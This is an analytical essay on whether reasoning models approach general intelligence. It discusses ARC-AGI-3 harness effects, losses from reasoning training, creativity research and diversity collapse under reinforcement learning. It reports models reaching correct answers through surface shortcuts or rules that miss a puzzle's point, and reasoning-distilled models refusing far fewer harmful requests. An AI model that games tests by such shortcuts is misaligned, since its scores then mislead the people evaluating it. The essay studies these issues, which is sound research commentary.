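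TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. That gap does not measure progress between models, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing old material tripled GPT-5.6's score. If that applied to the 7.8%, the earlier model would have reached about 23%, so better memory alone doesn't get a model to 99.9%.

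TNW also notes that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. With effort set to "none", the model still has its reasoning training and can work through problems in its visible notes, which may be why "none" beat "low" in the Standard harness. The 34-point gap therefore doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary.

Results from other harnesses call for more caution, because designers can build in knowledge of the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that Duke researchers developed using a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize also wrote a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A perfect score on those games is therefore weak evidence of general ability. That includes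 the one ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists for a system called Tycho. NVIDIA says its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and attributes the gain to the design of the whole system.

### How unfamiliar were the games?

The Astra result is strong evidence against the view that reasoning models can't learn anything new. With the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is demanding because it leaves out people who failed to finish the level. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

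A simpler way to get a high score is to practise on similar games. ARC Prize thinks this happened with its first two sets of puzzles. A model can generate new puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful attempts, until the private puzzles are not very different from those it has seen. Companies could do the same with games. Anthropic has not explained the jump in Claude Opus 5's score, according to The Decoder, which considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible factors.

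High scores can also come from the wrong method. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models could do very well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". Shortcuts seem less likely to explain Astra's results, because a random player has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing an ordinary level, and a shortcut that works on one game would rarely help on another. Astra's notes also listed objects, rules and planned moves in a compact code it made up for each game.

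Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model does well because it practised on similar games or because it is really learning, and both may contribute. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games would still have to discover the rules of each private one. That skill is more general than solving one kind of puzzle, but narrower than being able to learn any skill a person can.

The games don't test how models handle work without checkable answers. Each level ends when the player wins, so success is as clear as in a mathematics contest. ARC Prize itself says that the games, with their fixed, closed-ended rules and goals, don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that Astra's score doesn't make it AGI.

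### Tasks that no program can mark

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* looked at what models do when a problem is poorly defined. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, the researchers collected 171,485 chains of thought from 17 models, along with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. They marked each passage for 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, working backwards from the goal, or representing the problem differently.

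The models used a fairly wide range of these elements on well-defined problems such as mathematics. On moral dilemmas and open-ended case studies they used fewer, mostly working forward one step at a time with simple plausibility checks. Successful answers to the difficult problems tended to show more variety and more reorganising of the problem, as did the human recordings. When asked to design a health care reform, one person named a strategy, split the problem into parts and judged how credible the sources were. R1 also split up the problem but rarely changed strategy.

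A correlation like this doesn't prove that the narrower reasoning caused the failures. The human comparison is also imperfect, because people thinking aloud for a researcher have a reason to announce their strategy. But the researchers also ran an experiment in which they prompted models to follow patterns common in successful answers, such as picking out the relevant information before building a structure. Accuracy rose by more than 20% in relative terms for some of the stronger models, and by up to 60% in particular cases, with the largest gains on dilemmas and other poorly structured problems, but some weaker models did much worse.

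The stronger models could reason in more varied ways when told to, but didn't do so often enough on their own. This fits a training process that rewards answers but never rewards choosing a good approach to a vague problem. All the models were open and many were small, and the researchers don't know whether the leading companies' models behave the same way.

Reasoning training can also damage abilities a model already had. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) compared chat models with reasoning models that other developers had made from them. Two of the reasoning models, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, came from the same chat model.

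| Test | Original chat model | OpenThinker-32B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.1% | 58.1% | 43.8% |
| General tasks, without mathematics, code or reasoning (LiveBench) | 53.9% | 45.5% | 34.4% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 77.3% | 54.2% | 37.3% |
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongReject) | 95.0% | 46.0% | 49.4% |

A larger model, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs, did better. It gained a point on MMLU-Pro but lost 13 on IFEval. In one case it interpreted the request and planned the answer correctly, but then added an extra "the" to a closing phrase that the user had specified. On LiveBench, it gained five points in data analysis but lost more than ten in language comprehension. Zhao and colleagues attribute the data analysis gain to the amount of code-like data in the model's training, which resembled the tables in the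 test.

However, these models all learned by imitating another model's chains of thought rather than by reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues could not make the same comparison for models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, because the developers had not released the intermediate versions. The losses also differed greatly between OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, so they depend heavily on the training data. DeepSeek added general examples and preference models to R1's training partly to avoid such problems, and other large developers can do the same.

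Some of the lost ability was probably still there. When Zhao and colleagues replaced s1.1-32B's chain of thought with a short summary, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 43.8% to 69.6%, slightly above the original chat model's. GPT-4o wrote the summaries and may have corrected some mistakes, but the size of the recovery suggests that long, repetitive chains had kept the model from using what it knew.

### Learning on the job

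Some sceptics think there is a more fundamental obstacle than the choice of practice problems. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling up language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now back in an age of research.

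The argument is that people learn from much less experience than AI systems do and keep learning, whereas developers fix a language model's weights at the end of training. The article's author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on roads, more than 130,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a teenager has already spent 16 years learning to see and move, and Waymo may have needed far fewer miles to drive as well as it does. Waymo's system also isn't a language model. But the gap is so large that these corrections are unlikely to remove it.

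LeCun's alternative would predict a compressed description of what will happen next, leaving out irrelevant detail, instead of predicting the exact next word as a language model does. It could try out actions in its internal model of the world before taking them, and so learn from fewer mistakes. A robot using one of Meta's early versions moved objects it had not seen before. Transformer describes some alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical, although companies already use world models, which learn how the world works, to make realistic images and train self-driving cars. It also reports little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

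The best reply is that a model can learn without changing its weights, by writing down what it discovers and reading it later. Astra did this in ARC-AGI-3, learning the rules of each new game from about half as many actions as the typical successful person needed. The rise from 62.7% to 99.9% shows how much a model can gain from better record-keeping, which developers can improve with ordinary engineering. They can also periodically retrain a model on what its copies have learned, which would pass one copy's lessons on to all of them.

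This reply answers the first part of the argument better than the second. Each ARC-AGI-3 game is short enough for a person to finish in about 20 minutes, and its rules fit into a page or so of notes. Someone starting a new job learns for months, and much of what they learn is hard to write down, such as which of a client's complaints are serious or when a result looks too good. A harness that condenses its records also has to discard information before it is clear what will matter. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage of new information on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and success at short games is no evidence that later models have solved that problem. A better test would be to give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improves.

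## Why might goal-directed reasoning suppress the thinking that creativity needs?

Over six months, a good new employee would also notice problems that nobody had asked about. Some critics doubt that reasoning models can do this, because developers train them to reach set answers and users give them set questions. The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. General intelligence includes creativity.
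2. Creativity needs exploratory thinking.
3. Reasoning towards a fixed goal discards thoughts that don't seem to serve the goal.
4. So more of this reasoning does not bring general intelligence closer, and it may get in the way.

The claim about discarding thoughts has three versions. In the first, people who concentrate on a goal dismiss stray thoughts, including the occasional one that would have led to an insight. In the second, training that rewards only right answers makes a model's unusual approaches rarer, until it hardly ever tries them. In the third, a model working on a question never follows up anything else, however its developers trained it. These versions are largely independent, so people might think better when their minds wander without the same being true of a language model.

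Training could suppress unusual methods by mostly reinforcing standard ones. Suppose a model uses a standard method in 90% of its attempts and an unusual one in 10%. The standard method works half the time and the unusual one 5% of the time. In every 1,000 attempts, the standard method gives 450 right answers and the unusual one gives 5, so only about 1% of the attempts that training reinforces use the unusual method.

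Training instead reinforces an unusual method on problems that only that method can solve. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, DeepSeek's formula gives it a score of about +3.9, more than twice what each correct attempt gets when four succeed. Whether training removes unusual methods therefore depends on how many practice problems need them.

### Kinds of creativity

The psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced the distinction between convergent and divergent thinking in the 1950s. In a typical test of divergent thinking, people list as many unusual uses for a brick as they can. A typical convergent task is to find the one word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" (the answer is "ice").

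Creativity may need exploratory, divergent thinking, but it also needs goal-directed thinking. Franceschelli and Musolesi's *On the Creativity of AI Agents* starts from the standard definition, under which a creative idea must be both original and effective. Someone who lists fifty uses for a brick still has to work out which of them are any good, and that takes largely convergent thinking.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity into three kinds.

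| Kind | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Combinational | Joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way | A pun |
| Exploratory | Finding new possibilities within the rules of a field or style | A new strategy in chess |
| Transformational | Changing the rules, so that people can think of things they couldn't before | Non-Euclidean geometry |

A fixed goal should affect the three kinds of creativity differently. Exploratory creativity often has a fixed goal, as when a mathematician tries to prove a stated theorem. Combinational creativity can depend on a thought from outside the problem, which a person who is concentrating might dismiss. Transformational creativity has the most trouble with fixed goals, because it can change the terms used to state the goal, and its early steps may not look like progress.

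How much creativity general intelligence requires depends on the definition. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, quote Boden's view that scientists win Nobel Prizes for imaginative problem-solving rather than for overturning their field. Very few people do anything transformational. A system could therefore match a well-educated adult without transformational creativity, but it would need that creativity to replace the whole scientific community.

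Franceschelli and Musolesi think that current AI agents can manage combinational and exploratory creativity but not transformational creativity. Their main reason is that a language model picks each step from a probability model of human language, so it stays within what humans have already thought. This is not convincing, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text, and reinforcement learning can make text more probable even if people would rarely write it. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a trivial example.

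### A maze in which aiming for the exit fails

The clearest demonstration that a goal can get in its own way is a computer experiment from well before reasoning models. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes small random changes to them and copies the ones that score best. Their candidates were small neural networks, each of which steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time. The usual way to score a robot is by how close it finishes to the exit:

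*fitness = constant − final distance from the exit*

In the harder of the two mazes, the robot has to move well away from the exit before it can reach it, and some dead ends stop just short of the exit. A robot that drives into one of these dead ends scores better than one that starts along the real route, because it finishes closer to the exit, so the algorithm drops the robot on the real route. Lehman and Stanley call a goal like this deceptive and compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together first.

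Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing where others have not:

*novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots*

The comparison includes the current population and an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze, "distance" means the squared distance between two finishing points.

In a made-up example with k = 2, robot A finishes in the dead end, 10 units from the exit, and its two nearest neighbours finished 1 and 3 units away from it. Its novelty is (1² + 3²) ÷ 2 = 5. Robot B finishes in an empty corridor, 60 units from the exit, with its neighbours 20 and 30 units away, so its novelty is (20² + 30²) ÷ 2 = 650. Scoring by novelty therefore favours B, although scoring by closeness to the exit would favour A. As more robots finish in the dead end, the novelty score for finishing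 there falls, and the population spreads through the maze until one robot happens to reach the exit.

Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that randomly chose which robots to copy. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness | Choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
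| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, rewarding closeness always worked eventually, but took about three times as many trials as rewarding novelty. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random.

Novelty search also failed when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls. Robots could then drive off into empty space in countless slightly different directions, and each finishing point counted as new. The method works when the environment limits how many different things a robot can do, or when somebody has chosen a measure that counts only the differences that matter. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley chose to compare the robots' finishing points. Their software also checked whether each robot had reached the exit, so that they would know when to stop the search.

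The closest parallel in reasoning models is guided search. If the right route looks bad at first, the model that scores partial solutions will drop it, just as the algorithm dropped the robots that turned away from the exit. Training that scores only final answers doesn't penalize a model for spending thousands of tokens on an approach that looks hopeless, as long as the answer is right. But such training gives no direction on problems that the model never solves. The maze is therefore a better argument against scoring each step than against reasoning training in general.

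### Do people think better when their minds wander?

Many people find that an answer comes to them after they put a problem aside. Psychologists call the benefit of such a break incubation. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of 117 studies and found that breaks help, more so on divergent tasks than on verbal and visual puzzles that depend on a single insight. Breaks also helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand. This suggests that concentrated work and time away from it complement each other, which we would not expect if concentration simply suppressed creativity.

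According to *Propensity or diversity?*, Sio and Ormerod also found that an easy task during the break generally helped more than a demanding task or rest. People's minds wander more during easy tasks, so researchers began to suspect that mind wandering caused the benefit.

The best-known evidence for this comes from Baird and colleagues (2012). They gave people the unusual uses test twice. Between the tests, one group did an easy task, one did a demanding task, one sat quietly and one had no break. Only the easy-task group improved, and *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* notes that this group also reported much more mind wandering than the others. But the researchers varied the task, not the mind wandering itself, so something else about easy tasks could explain the result. For instance, an easy task leaves people free to keep thinking about the problem deliberately.

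Later studies have mostly failed to find the benefit. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) reviews several of them. Smeekens and Kane (2016) interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, which is more reliable than asking them afterwards. People whose minds wandered more did no better at divergent thinking after the break, whether the break task was easy or hard. Two more recent studies used the same kind of easy task as Baird and colleagues and found no advantage either. In another study, people who concentrated on their breathing during the break did better than people who did the easy task, although they reported less mind wandering.

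Du and colleagues then tested 85 people. Mind wandering had no significant effect on divergent thinking. People produced more ideas after the break, but everyone had a break, so they could have improved just because they were trying a second time. On the three-word puzzles, people who noticed their minds wandering did better on easy puzzles they had already seen, and people whose minds wandered without their noticing did worse on new puzzles of medium difficulty. With so many comparisons, these few significant results could easily be due to chance.

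There is also evidence that controlling one's thoughts helps creativity. Welhaf, Smeekens and colleagues (2025) note that people's executive abilities, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, predict how creatively they think, and that the effects of mind wandering remain unclear.

Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that thinking aloud made people worse at insight problems, where the solution tends to arrive suddenly, but not at problems that people solve step by step. This may be relevant to reasoning models because a chain of thought is a kind of constant thinking aloud, but the analogy is weak. Talking may interfere with thinking that a person does without words, whereas a language model needs the written text to carry its intermediate results from one run to the next.

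The evidence from humans is much stronger for taking breaks than for letting the mind wander. The implications for AI depend on why breaks work, and psychologists have three main explanations. If a break helps people forget a misleading approach, a model can get the same benefit by starting again without the earlier text. This might help with R1's tendency to return to framings it had already tried. If people consciously keep working on the problem during the break, the equivalent for a model is more inference compute. Ordinary reasoning models would be missing something only if the mind does useful unconscious work that concentration prevents.

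### A machine that daydreams

In *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay, the writer Gwern takes this last possibility seriously. He starts with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's question of why no language model had made a major discovery, given how much knowledge they contain. Gwern suggests two reasons. Models can't learn from experience after training, and they do nothing between prompts, while a human brain is always active and sometimes produces an idea about something the person hasn't thought about for years. Gwern finds that his own thoughts of this kind stop during demanding intellectual work and surge during a break, as if the work had crowded them out. This applies the argument to humans, though it rests on one person's observation of himself.

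Gwern proposes to give language models something similar, with a loop that runs in the background:

1. A program picks two items at random from a store of facts.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model, the critic, scores the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Good ideas go into the store, where the program can combine them with other items.

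The loop would never run out of material. A store of n items contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so a million items make about 500 billion pairs, and each new idea adds another million pairs. But nearly all the pairs are useless, so the critic matters a lot. Suppose one pair in a million produces a good idea and the critic wrongly accepts one bad idea in a thousand. It would then accept about a thousand bad ideas for every good one, and the bad ideas would also go into the store. Gwern recognises this danger and asks whether an outside judge should review ideas before the system saves them.

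Gwern guesses, by analogy with people, that daydreaming could also cost up to 20 times as much as the ordinary work. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, but a company might run the daydreaming loop itself and use the results to train cheaper models.

Patel's question has become somewhat less compelling since 2025, because reasoning models have solved open problems in mathematics. The proposal still helps assess the counterargument, because it uses ordinary language models. Each step of the loop has a goal, such as finding a connection or scoring an idea, and only the choice of the pair is undirected. If a loop like this works, the answering version of the counterargument describes how people use models rather than a limit on what models can do. Better reasoning would also help by improving the critic.

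### Is understanding the real problem?

Budd, a mathematician, and Scarfe, who hosts interviews about AI, base their essay partly on conversations with Kenneth Stanley, who co-authored the maze experiment. Stanley believes nearly all ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to them look unrelated to the goal beforehand. The essay gives the example of YouTube, which began as a video dating site.

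One example is Picbreeder, a website that Stanley launched in 2007. Users picked an image they liked from a small set, the site generated variations on it, and the process repeated. A small neural network drew each image. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull, although the users who made those choices had not been trying to make one. In the skull's network, single parameters controlled meaningful features, such as opening the mouth or closing an eye. When researchers trained the same kind of network directly to draw the skull, the picture was almost identical, but the network's internal structure was tangled and had no such controls.

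If this were true of AI in general, it would strongly support the training version, since a model could reach all the right answers and still be hard to build on. But Budd and Scarfe admit the comparison was not quite fair. A network trained to draw only one picture doesn't need to learn anything general about faces. Reasoning models train on huge numbers of different problems, so training reinforces a method more often if it works on many of them.

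Unlike Stanley, Budd and Scarfe think AI systems lack creativity because they lack deep understanding of the fields they work in, not because they have goals. They agree with Boden that constraints make creativity possible, since a composer who drops every rule produces noise. Unlike a goal such as closeness to the exit, a constraint rules out some moves without ranking the rest. For example, the outer walls of the maze didn't indicate where the exit was, but novelty search hardly ever found it without them.

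According to Budd and Scarfe, reasoning models have the same basic problems as other language models. They note that the models that won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad solved five of the six problems, and that an analyst at Epoch AI thought only the problem the models missed needed creativity and abstraction. They also cite a test on simple grid puzzles where reasoning models got up to 77.7% right, compared with 73% for people, but more often than people reached the right answer with a rule that missed the point of the puzzle.

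This was reasonable evidence in January 2026, but the models tested are now old, and Budd and Scarfe accept that newer ones might do better on the puzzles. One missed problem is also very little evidence. Their explanation is flawed too, because it describes a reasoning model as one that developers have tuned to produce chains of thought like those in its training data. That description fits models that learn by imitating worked solutions, but not R1-Zero, which learned mainly from whether its answers were right.

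### What the argument leaves out

Even if the first three steps of the argument are true, it doesn't follow that more reasoning brings general intelligence no closer. If creative work needs both exploration and careful checking, a system that improves at checking is closer to doing the work, though it may not be able to do all of it. To show that reasoning gets in the way, critics would need measurements showing that models lose more in exploration than they gain in checking.

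Exploring can itself be a goal, although the argument also treats having a goal and exploring as opposites. Novelty search itself works by maximising a number. Franceschelli and Musolesi mention existing reinforcement learning methods that reward a system for visiting unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra also had to explore the games in ARC-AGI-3 before it could win them. The difficulty is deciding what counts as worthwhile exploration. A model rewarded for being different can produce endless trivial variations, as the robots did when they drove off into empty space.

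One proposed solution is to require that a system's products be both novel and learnable, an idea Budd and Scarfe take from researchers at Google DeepMind. An observer should keep being surprised by the system's products, but should also get better at predicting them by studying earlier ones. This rules out noise such as television static, which nobody can learn to predict, but it doesn't distinguish important ideas from trivial ones that follow a pattern.

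Another reply is that a person has to stop working to follow a stray thought, but a company can have machines make a thousand attempts in parallel and let most of them fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does something like this. Language models propose many changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs feed into the next round. Budd and Scarfe credit it with a method for multiplying four-by-four matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969.

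Parallel attempts help only if the model has a realistic chance of producing the unusual idea. If one attempt in a million would contain it, a thousand attempts will find it about 0.1% of the time. Running more independent attempts also doesn't direct the model away from what it has already tried, as a search for novelty would. In the hard maze, random selection succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, while novelty search, which recorded where robots had been, succeeded in 39. A harness could keep a similar record of a language model's attempts and prompt it for something different each time.

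A third reply is that machines don't have to be creative in the way people are. Budd and Scarfe borrow the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison with aeroplanes, which fly, but not as birds do. Their best example is AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with a move that he called creative and beautiful. AlphaGo's only goal was to win. It found the move by searching through possible continuations, guided by what it had learned from human games and from playing against itself.

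AlphaGo is a clear counterexample to the claim that a fixed goal prevents creativity, at least exploratory creativity. But it doesn't show that the same approach would work where the rules can change. AlphaGo could not play even a slightly altered version of Go without retraining, and a program can check perfectly whether a game of Go has been won.

People still chose the problems, giving AlphaGo the game of Go and AlphaEvolve the matrices. Franceschelli and Musolesi quote the physicists Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld, who wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution", and add that people tend to be more creative with problems they have found for themselves. The psychologist Mark Runco goes further and calls the output of AI "pseudo-creativity", partly because AI doesn't find its own problems and has no motivation of its own to solve them.

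Budd and Scarfe reply that a program can prove theorems without caring about them. That addresses motivation, but not the skill of choosing problems. A scientist who solves important problems adequately contributes more than one who solves dull problems brilliantly. A model can easily suggest a thousand research questions, but picking the few that matter is hard. It may take years to find out which ones those were, so no program can grade the choice during training. Developers could use old questions whose importance is now clear, but they would need a model trained only on text from before the answers came in. Otherwise, the model could recall which questions mattered from its training text.

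People can keep choosing the problems in the meantime. Mathematics, medicine and engineering have many open questions that experts already consider important, and a system that could only answer those would still be very useful. It would meet some definitions of AGI, but not one that requires it to do all of a scientist's job.

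## Do reasoning training and longer thinking make models less original?

A system can be original in how it solves problems even when people choose the problems. Researchers test this by giving a model the same task many times and comparing the results. A trained model's answers are often more alike than its base model's, which researchers call diversity collapse. If the chain of thought causes this, turning off the thinking should bring the variety back, but if training causes it, the collapse will last because the change is in the model's weights.

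### How training favours the commoner method

Suppose a model has two methods that both solve a problem. It uses method A in 30% of attempts and method B in 10%, and the other 60% of attempts are wrong. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.4. The model holds a score for each of the three options, and an option's probability is proportional to e raised to its score (a softmax). A policy-gradient step, the basic move in this kind of reinforcement learning, changes each score on average by

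*step size × probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward)*

A step of size 1 has these effects:

| Option | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | +0.18 | 38.3% |
| Method B | 10% | +0.06 | 11.3% |
| Wrong answer | 60% | −0.24 | 50.4% |

Both methods become more common, but A gains more because the model uses it more often, so training reinforces it more often. The ratio of A to B rises from 3 to about 3.4.

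If training continues in small steps, the model uses A 80% of the time and B 10% when its accuracy reaches 90%. At 99% accuracy, it uses A 95% of the time and B 4%. The model therefore uses B at least as often as it did at the start until accuracy passes 90%, and then B's share falls quickly. Stopping training a little early would preserve B, though accuracy would be slightly lower.

Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, reach the same conclusion for an exact, averaged version of GRPO, the group-scoring method that DeepSeek-AI used for R1. In a January 2026 preprint, they had concluded instead that GRPO leaves the ratio between two correct methods unchanged on average. That would be true if each step multiplied the probability of every correct method by the same factor, as they then assumed. B could still disappear eventually by chance. It has a 19% probability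 of not appearing in 16 attempts at a problem, and training can't reinforce a method that doesn't appear.

Neither description fits a real language model exactly, because the same weights produce every method, so changing them to favour one method also affects the others. But under both descriptions, rewarding correctness alone does nothing to protect a rare method that works.

### A reward for being different

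Luyten and van der Schaar propose rewarding variety as well as correctness. If we leave out a term that keeps the model close to a reference copy, training maximises

*average correctness + α × entropy − β × overlap*

Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over all possible chains of thought. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many of them. Overlap, in its simplest form, is the probability that two independent attempts are both right and use the same method. The weights α and β set how much each term counts.

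The objective includes an overlap term because entropy doesn't measure whether attempts differ in meaning. Suppose a model is always right and splits its attempts evenly between two wordings of the same proof. Its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that splits its attempts evenly between two different proofs has the same entropy, but its overlap is 0.5 instead of 1, so it scores better on the full objective.

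Too much weight on variety makes the model wrong more often, because wrong answers never count as overlap. For example, in a problem with two correct methods and one wrong answer, with α set to 0.1, the best solution gives the wrong answer a probability of about 0.03% if β is 0.25, but about 8% if β is 0.9.

The proofs concern an idealised system that adjusts the probability of every chain directly. Luyten and van der Schaar prove that training this system with enough entropy leads to a single best mixture, in which every chain keeps some probability. They tested the idea only in simulations with 12 possible chains, eight of which were correct and used one of three methods. When the simulated model learned from its own correct answers without a variety reward, it settled on one chain almost immediately. With the full reward, it kept all three methods and rarely gave wrong answers.

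But all three methods also survived with the entropy term alone, so the simulation doesn't show that the overlap term is necessary to keep them. The simulation also took as given which chains used the same method. A developer would need a program that could recognise this in real mathematics, which is much harder. Luyten and van der Schaar did not try the reward on a language model.

### More attempts can reverse the ranking

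If training removes methods that work, the model should no longer be able to solve some problems that require those methods. Pass@k can reveal this because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right.

Suppose one model solves each of ten problems in 20% of attempts, while a second always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt at each problem, the first model averages 20% and the second scores 70%. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the first model averages 74% with six attempts and nearly 100% with 64, while the second stays at 70%. Most users would prefer the second model, but the first can solve more of the problems when given many attempts.

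In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

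A model with hundreds of attempts can hit the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had found the answer to 25 questions that it usually got wrong, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was valid. For the trained model, the figure was 23 out of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base models' success, although the sample is small. The curves also crossed in programming, where guessing is hardly possible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

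Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the trained models' chains of thought. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable at what they could already do, but had not taught them new ways of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger one learned to solve new problems.

This is the best evidence that the exploration a model loses in training can outweigh the reliability it gains, at least for someone who can run many attempts and has a verifier to pick out the right one. But the mathematics models were trained mostly on school and competition problems that the base models could often solve, so they rarely needed to find anything new. Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than methods, so a model that lost four of its five ways to solve a problem would keep the same score as long as the fifth still worked.

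### Can better training avoid the loss?

Most replies to Yue and colleagues attribute their findings to how the models were trained. In 2025, researchers at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks, a method they called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They reported that the model learned to solve some problems that its starting model had failed on every attempt. If so, reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

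*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning usually stalls at the base model's limit because the model fails every attempt at some problems, leaving no successful attempts to reinforce. It proposes a curriculum that selects and orders practice problems so that the model can work up to the hard ones.

Other developers change the reward. In pass@k training, a group of k attempts earns the reward if any one of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by

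*k × (1 − p)^(k − 1)*

times as much. With eight attempts, this factor is about 0.06 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 6.9 for one it solves 2% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on problems where the usual methods mostly fail, which is where an unusual method is most likely to be useful. It doesn't fully solve the problem of A and B, since both still earn the same reward, but the pressure in favour of A fades much sooner as the model improves.

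A third kind of reward encourages variety within one chain of thought. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Thinking Schemata Elicit Better Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewarded models for changing approach and proposing several candidate answers, as well as for being right. Their models beat standard GRPO in mathematics and also improved at pass@k. Their smaller, 7-billion-parameter model outscored four other methods intended to preserve diversity, including pass@k training. Human annotators found that the models recovered better from a mistaken first attempt. Such training might also reduce rumination like R1's.

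Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *All Roads Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in models that reason about images. On geometry questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning kept setting up equations even when this led to errors, while its base model sometimes tried a simpler check. With as few as four attempts per problem, the base models solved more problems than the trained ones. Most of the variety disappeared within the first 20 training steps, much earlier than the example of A and B would suggest. Perhaps a model learns one style of answer first and then uses it for everything. Tian and colleagues then sorted attempts into groups with similar reasoning, compared each attempt only with others in its group, and gave higher rewards when the groups were far apart. Average scores were 2% to 7% higher than those of strong alternatives.

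These results suggest that particular training methods cause collapse, and that it isn't an unavoidable consequence of correct reasoning. However, the results come from small models, and rewarding variety is most useful in fields like mathematics, where a verifier can reject answers that are different but wrong.

### Where the variety disappears

A reasoning model usually goes through several stages of training, so a comparison of the base model with the finished one can't show which stage did the damage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the stages with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released copies from throughout its training. All the copies had 7 billion parameters and came from the same base model, but they belonged to three lines:

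- Think, the reasoning line, first imitated about 2.3 million chains of thought from two other reasoning models. It then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.
- Instruct, the ordinary chat line, went through the same three kinds of training with more varied data and no written reasoning.
- RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

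Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics to stories. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured diversity as the average distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
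|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

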